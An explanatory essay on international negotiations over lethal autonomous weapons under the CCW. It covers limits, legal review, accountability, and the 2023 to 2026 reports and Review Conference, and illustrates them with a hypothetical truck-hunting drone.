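The word "appropriate" leaves the content of training to each state. The Chair had wanted users to learn the system's capabilities and limitations. The ICRC explains that this matters because darkness, bad weather or enemy deception can change how well a sensor works. If snow raised the drone's error rate to 4%, another invented figure, the small search area would produce 0.8 expected mistakes instead of 0.2. Only an operator who knew this would think of shrinking the area or calling off the mission.

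### Whether "when necessary" weakens the law

Stop Killer Robots objected that paragraph 22 "arguably weakens what is already required by international law", because it lets states decide whether any limits are needed. A government could claim to have considered limits and found them unnecessary.

This is hard to sustain as a statement about the law. A non-binding report cannot reduce a treaty obligation, and paragraph 22 begins by holding states to their obligations. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for example, requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. Customary law imposes the same duties on states outside the Protocol. The commander in the example must therefore confine the drone to 4 square kilometres if the army can do so without losing the trucks and this would spare civilians. Queguiner, in an article on Article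 57 in the ICRC's journal, observes that treaties on particular weapons merely apply the Protocol's existing precautions to specific means of warfare. Paragraph 22 is best read the same way. The ICRC said after the session that users "must take these actions" to comply with IHL.

The campaign was right, however, that the wording is poor. "Necessary" most naturally means necessary for compliance, which is the subject of the sentence before it. But states are obliged to do what compliance requires, so the verb for such limits ought to be "must". "Should" suits a limit that is prudent but not legally required, such as a time limit on the submarine-hunting drone in an empty ocean. The paragraph therefore understates the duty in the cases where civilians are most at risk.

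Article 57 also does not specify how strict a limit must be. It requires feasible precautions, meaning those that are practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander who must find a missile launcher before it fires may reasonably decide that 4 square kilometres is too small an area to search.

The ICRC adds that the nature of an autonomous weapon does not excuse omitting a precaution. If a weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, the rules may require using another available weapon that allows intervention and would reduce civilian harm. A self-deactivation mechanism alone does not fulfil the duty to take precautions. Under the American-led draft articles, using an autonomous weapon can itself sometimes be the feasible precaution, for example when it would cause less harm than the alternatives.

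### The ICRC's more specific limits

The ICRC called the limits in paragraph 22 important but thought them too general to have a real effect. For autonomous weapons that it would not ban outright, its 2025 position paper proposes these treaty rules:

- Targets: only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. This excludes a hotel that houses troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.
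- Situations: only places where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- Duration, area and scale: limits on all three, including the number of engagements, though the ICRC suggests no figures.
- Supervision: as far as feasible, a human user who can supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it. Where this is not feasible, the weapon needs an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism.

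The ICRC presents these rules as close to current practice, in which an operator almost always watches the weapon.

These limits would forbid some attacks that existing law may allow. In the worked example, even the search of 4 square kilometres would be illegal, because the area contains about 20 civilian vehicles. If the army shelled the road instead, civilians might be worse off. This is the best argument for leaving the decision to the commander, as the American-led articles do.

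An advantage of the ICRC's rule is that commanders and later investigators can check whether civilians are present more easily than they can check an error rate. The ICRC also expects error rates to be higher in war than in tests, because enemies jam and deceive sensors. That is a good reason to distrust the drone's 1% error rate, but it does not show that the alternative weapon would be safer.

### Legal review

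Under paragraph 23, states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon are to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The Group took this almost word for word from Guiding Principle (e), which follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

Article 36 binds only the parties to the Protocol. Paragraph 23 refers to the obligations that states already have, so it does not extend the article to the United States, India or Israel. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) argues that Article 36 codifies an existing customary duty to implement legal rules in good faith. On that view, every state must review its weapons in some way, because it cannot follow the rules on weapons in good faith without checking whether its own weapons break them. The United States, although not a party to the Protocol, co-sponsored draft articles that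 list legal reviews among the measures developers should take.

The Protocol does not prescribe a method for reviewing weapons. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, an undated page written some time after 2006, reported that only a few countries were known to have formal review mechanisms.

A reviewer has to consider the weapon's normal or expected use. States need not foresee every misuse, because "almost any weapon can be misused in a way that would be prohibited", according to the ICRC's commentary in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*. The reviewer applies the treaties and customary rules that bind the state in question, so two governments can lawfully reach different conclusions about the same weapon. The ICRC adds that the reviewer of an autonomous weapon must be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do.

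The reviewer must decide whether a weapon would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", and so can attach conditions to an approval. The drone in the example might be approved for daylight use in thinly populated country but not for use in towns. An army could in this way turn the general limits of paragraph 22 into binding orders for a particular weapon. The ICRC believes that a rigorous review should already produce many of the limits it proposes, but it does not regard reviews as a substitute for international rules.

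The Chair's draft said reviewers should consider the weapon's technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of targets, but the Group dropped this list. It kept the encouragement to share good practice voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. This mostly repeated what the Group said in 2019, when it called such exchanges potentially beneficial and recorded that states are free to decide how they conduct reviews. The Group therefore did not answer Pakistan's complaint that other states cannot verify these reviews.

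The draft was weaker than the adopted text on one point. Its test was whether a weapon is "capable of being used in conformity with" the law, which a weapon with a single lawful use could pass. Paragraph 23 of the adopted text keeps the stricter test from Article 36.

Software updates are the hardest part of legal review. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review whenever a modification alters a weapon's function or effects. This is manageable when an army fits a larger warhead. But retraining software to recognise one more type of truck can change how it classifies every other vehicle, and inspecting the drone won't reveal the difference. Engineers would have to repeat the tests after each update, but an army at war may want updates every week.

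In 2018 the Group agreed that states must review a modification that "significantly changes the use" of an existing weapon. An update that raised the drone's error rate from 1% to 3% would not change its use, but it would triple the expected number of mistaken strikes. Paragraph 23 of the 2023 report does not mention modifications, so the report's best basis for reviewing them is the duty in paragraph 22 to ensure compliance throughout the weapon's life cycle.

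A weapon that learns after launch is even harder to review, because reviewers may never have seen the version of the software that selects the target. An army can avoid this by freezing the software between reviews, but then the weapon can't adapt during a mission.

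## Accountability, the 2019 Guiding Principles and the texts that followed

None of the 2023 conclusions deals with who is accountable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The Group had addressed this earlier, mainly in the Guiding Principles that the CCW parties endorsed in November 2019. Paragraph 17 of the 2023 report recalls the principles without repeating them, so the older texts remain the source for what states have agreed on accountability.

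### The eleven principles and the 2023 conclusions

The Group drew up ten of the principles in 2018 and added the one on human-machine interaction in 2019, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Digital Watch's overview of the Group's reports. The table compares shortened versions of all eleven with the 2023 text.

| Guiding Principle (2019) | 2023 conclusions | Relation |
|---|---|---|
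| (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS | 21(a) | Repeated |
| (b) Humans keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines | None | Only through paragraph 17 |
| (c) Human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use | 21(c) | Sharpened: control is "needed" |
| (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control | None | Only through paragraph 17 |
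| (e) States must determine whether the law would forbid a new weapon | 23 | Repeated |
| (f) Developers and buyers should consider hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation | None | Only through paragraph 17 |
| (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, testing and deployment | None | Only through paragraph 17 |
| (h) States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law | None | Only through paragraph 17 |
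| (i) Policy should not treat the technology as if it were human | None | Only through paragraph 17 |
| (j) Policy should not hamper peaceful uses | None | Only through paragraph 17 |
| (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject | None | Only through paragraph 17 |

Unlike 21(c), principle (c) lists some factors that determine how much human involvement a weapon needs, such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities, so it is more helpful in that respect.

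Several of the 2023 conclusions have no counterpart among the principles, but most of these draw on the Group's earlier reports. The rule against using weapons that are incapable of lawful use is a shortened version of a sentence in the Group's 2019 report. The same report mentioned training as one possible way to reduce risk, alongside testing and restrictive rules of engagement. The reminder that warring parties do not have an unlimited choice of weapons was in the Group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

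The limits on targets, duration, area and scale are the main addition. The closest earlier text is the chairperson's summary of the 2020 session, which Digital Watch also describes. The summary listed "constraints applied to the weapon system" among the points states might be able to agree on, but the Group did not adopt them.

The two texts also differ in standing. The CCW parties endorsed the principles in 2019, but in November 2023 they only "took note of" the Group's new conclusions, according to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2023). The UN General Assembly treats that phrase as expressing neither approval nor disapproval. A diplomat looking for agreed language on accountability is therefore better off quoting principles (b) and (d), although they are no more binding than the 2023 report.

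### Responsibility for a mistaken strike

In paragraph 19 of its 2022 report, the Group recognised that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including any that involves an autonomous weapon. It added that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. The 2023 report incorporates this only through its paragraph 17.

Suppose an army sends the truck-hunting drone from the worked example out in heavy snow. The drone mistakes a delivery van for a military truck and strikes it, killing the driver and a passenger.

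The state is responsible if the strike is its own act and breaches one of its obligations. The first condition is easy to meet, because international law treats what a state's armed forces do as the state's act. The government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software or the company that sold it.

The second condition is harder, because under IHL a strike that kills civilians by mistake can be lawful. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and they are judged on the information reasonably available at the time. If engineers had tested the drone thoroughly in snow and scouts had reported the road closed to civilians, there may have been no breach. If nobody had tested it in snow, the army probably failed to take a feasible precaution, and the state owes reparation, which can include compensation, even without proof that anyone meant to hit a civilian.

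Criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person intended or knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack at civilians is a war crime. An officer who sends the drone to hunt delivery vans, knowing they are civilian, commits that crime just as an officer with a rifle would. An officer who knows that snow quadruples the error rate and launches anyway is a borderline case, because courts and treaties differ on whether recklessness is enough. If nobody warned the officer about the snow, he or she has probably committed no crime.

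A commander can also be punished for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. But a drone cannot commit a crime, so this rule applies only when a human subordinate has committed one.

Critics call this an accountability gap. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group from 2024, told Reuters in March 2026 that some states want new rules to close it. According to the Reuters story, carried by ThePrint, Russia and the United States, among others, think existing law is enough.

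The accountability gap is real but easy to overstate. Ordinary bombs can also hit the wrong target without anyone committing a war crime, and national military law can punish carelessness that falls short of one. Autonomy mainly makes it harder to determine who is to blame. One team collects the images that train the software, another tests it, a third writes the manual, and an officer chooses the search area, so each can plausibly claim to have relied on the others.

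Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the Group that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong when applied to states, which remain responsible for unlawful attacks by their forces however little anyone controlled the weapon. It is more persuasive when applied to individuals, because a court can hardly convict an officer for an outcome the officer could neither foresee nor prevent.

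Paragraph 24 of the UN draft that Damico circulated in 2023 took a practical approach. It advised states to:

- operate autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of command and control;
- design them so that investigators can attribute responsibility for the consequences to individuals and states;
- train users adequately;
- adopt laws and procedures for assessing and attributing individual responsibility;
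- set up mechanisms for reporting and investigating incidents that may involve violations of IHL.

In the example, the advice on design might have led the army to have the drone store the image that prompted each strike, and under the last item someone would have examined it. Without such evidence, an outsider cannot tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one.

Only training and the chain of command are still covered, the latter by principle (d). The other three items have no equivalent in the adopted text or the principles. The legal loss was modest, since the draft used "should" and the Geneva Conventions already oblige states to prosecute the gravest violations. But existing law provides much less on designing a weapon so that investigators can find out afterwards what happened.

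### The 2023 mandate and the rolling text

The CCW parties decided the Group's next mandate in November 2023, again discussing it only in private. *CCW Report*, a newsletter by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, reports that Russia rejected several proposals by the meeting's chair and that the parties then met informally.

The parties asked the Group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding political declaration, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept the phrase. The Group had ten days of meetings a year and was to finish preferably before the end of 2025, but it needed 2026 as well.

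In den Bosch gathered the points of provisional agreement in the GGE on LAWS rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025 goes well beyond the 2023 conclusions.

| Subject | 2023 conclusions | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons | None | Weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks |
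| Weapons incapable of lawful use | No use | Also no manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer, except for training and countermeasures |
| Control | "Control" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Limits | Target types, duration, area, scale | Also the number of engagements, a defined perimeter and military objects only |
| Learning after launch | No provision | The system should be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention |
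| Legal review | New weapons | Also modifications with a significant impact on targeting functions or expected effects |
| Accountability | No provision | A separate section |

The rolling text defines "scale" by the number of engagements. Unlike the Group's 2018 wording, the text's provision on modifications would cover a software update that triples a drone's error rate.

The rolling text's section on accountability restores much of paragraph 24 and strengthens some of it. States "must" ensure individual accountability and "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations, whereas Damico's draft had used "should" for both. But because the mechanisms are internal, the army that launched a drone could also investigate its strike. The rolling text does not restore the advice to design weapons so that responsibility can be attributed,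 although it recommends interfaces that users can understand.

All of this was provisional, since the text opens with the understanding that no part of it has reached consensus until the whole has. The Group revised the text in June 2026, and UNODA lists two drafts of the final report, one from July and one from 3 September, the day before adoption.

### The report of September 2026

The Group adopted its report on the 2024 to 2026 sessions (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also records. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed. That is the total number of CCW parties, many of which do not usually attend.

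Delegations spent much of the final week on human control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one debate, shows the Chair proposing to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that a person must control the system continuously while it operates. Singapore similarly objected to an Irish proposal that humans keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout an operation, because incoming missiles may leave an air-defence crew only seconds, too little time to intervene meaningfully.

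The ICRC partly agreed. It said IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but does require humans to control the weapon's effects in each attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". The United Kingdom defended a wider meaning of "control", arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need.

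By then the draft no longer mentioned the number of engagements. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored, and the ICRC rejected the suggestion that it merely duplicated "scale". The ICRC also insisted that all the limits were a minimum, whatever their details in a particular case. Canada did not regard the limits as cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose measures to fit the circumstances.

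On the last day, a few hours before the text was adopted, in den Bosch explained paragraph 25, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The paragraph gives a working characterisation of the weapons, which is a clear advance on 2023. The characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The fact that people have chosen a class of targets does not by itself exclude a weapon if the system then decides which objects in that class to strike. The truck-hunting drone would therefore count as an autonomous weapon. In den Bosch contrasted such a class with a specific group that personnel have identified, such as a particular formation.

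At that point, the text also kept the 2023 conclusion on legal review in paragraph 37 and combined the 2023 reference to control with one to human judgement. Türkiye listed paragraph 37 among six that use "must". Judging by the order of the earlier drafts, the list probably also includes the bans on weapons incapable of lawful use and on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit.

Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that these paragraphs reflect obligations each state already has. It added that its acceptance did not make them settled customary law and that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. This weakens the report as evidence of customary law, at least against Türkiye.

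The last changes took place in closed talks. *The Washington Post* reported on 26 September that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, according to a summary by a news agency, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had reviewed. It named three deletions:

- a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner;
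- a requirement to take ethical considerations into account when using them;
- a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack.

None of these requirements was in the 2023 conclusions, which mention ethics only as a guide for the Group's own further work. The deletions therefore weakened the 2026 drafts but did not make the report weaker than the 2023 conclusions. The words "predictable" and "reliable" are not in the December 2025 rolling text either, so some delegations must have had them added during 2026 before they were removed again.

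The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Both generally hold that existing law is enough, which would explain at least the first deletion, since IHL does not expressly require weapons to be predictable.

In den Bosch later presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference, where CCW parties review the treaty every five years. The committee's chair said the agreed elements provided "an important basis" for its discussions, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

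### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW parties now had to decide what to do with the elements. In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft protocol by 2028 and fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries from different regions had already suggested a faster schedule, with a draft in 2027.

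The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November, a day late. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account and openly favours a treaty. A clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. But by Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which meant delegations had not agreed on them.

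The majority then gave way in stages. The proposed "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same kind of instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither.

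The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to go outside the CCW.

The Group's 2022 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", but the parties' request has changed from possible measures in 2022 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and now to an instrument itself. The CCW parties can still make the instrument a binding protocol, but only at a later meeting and only if no state objects.
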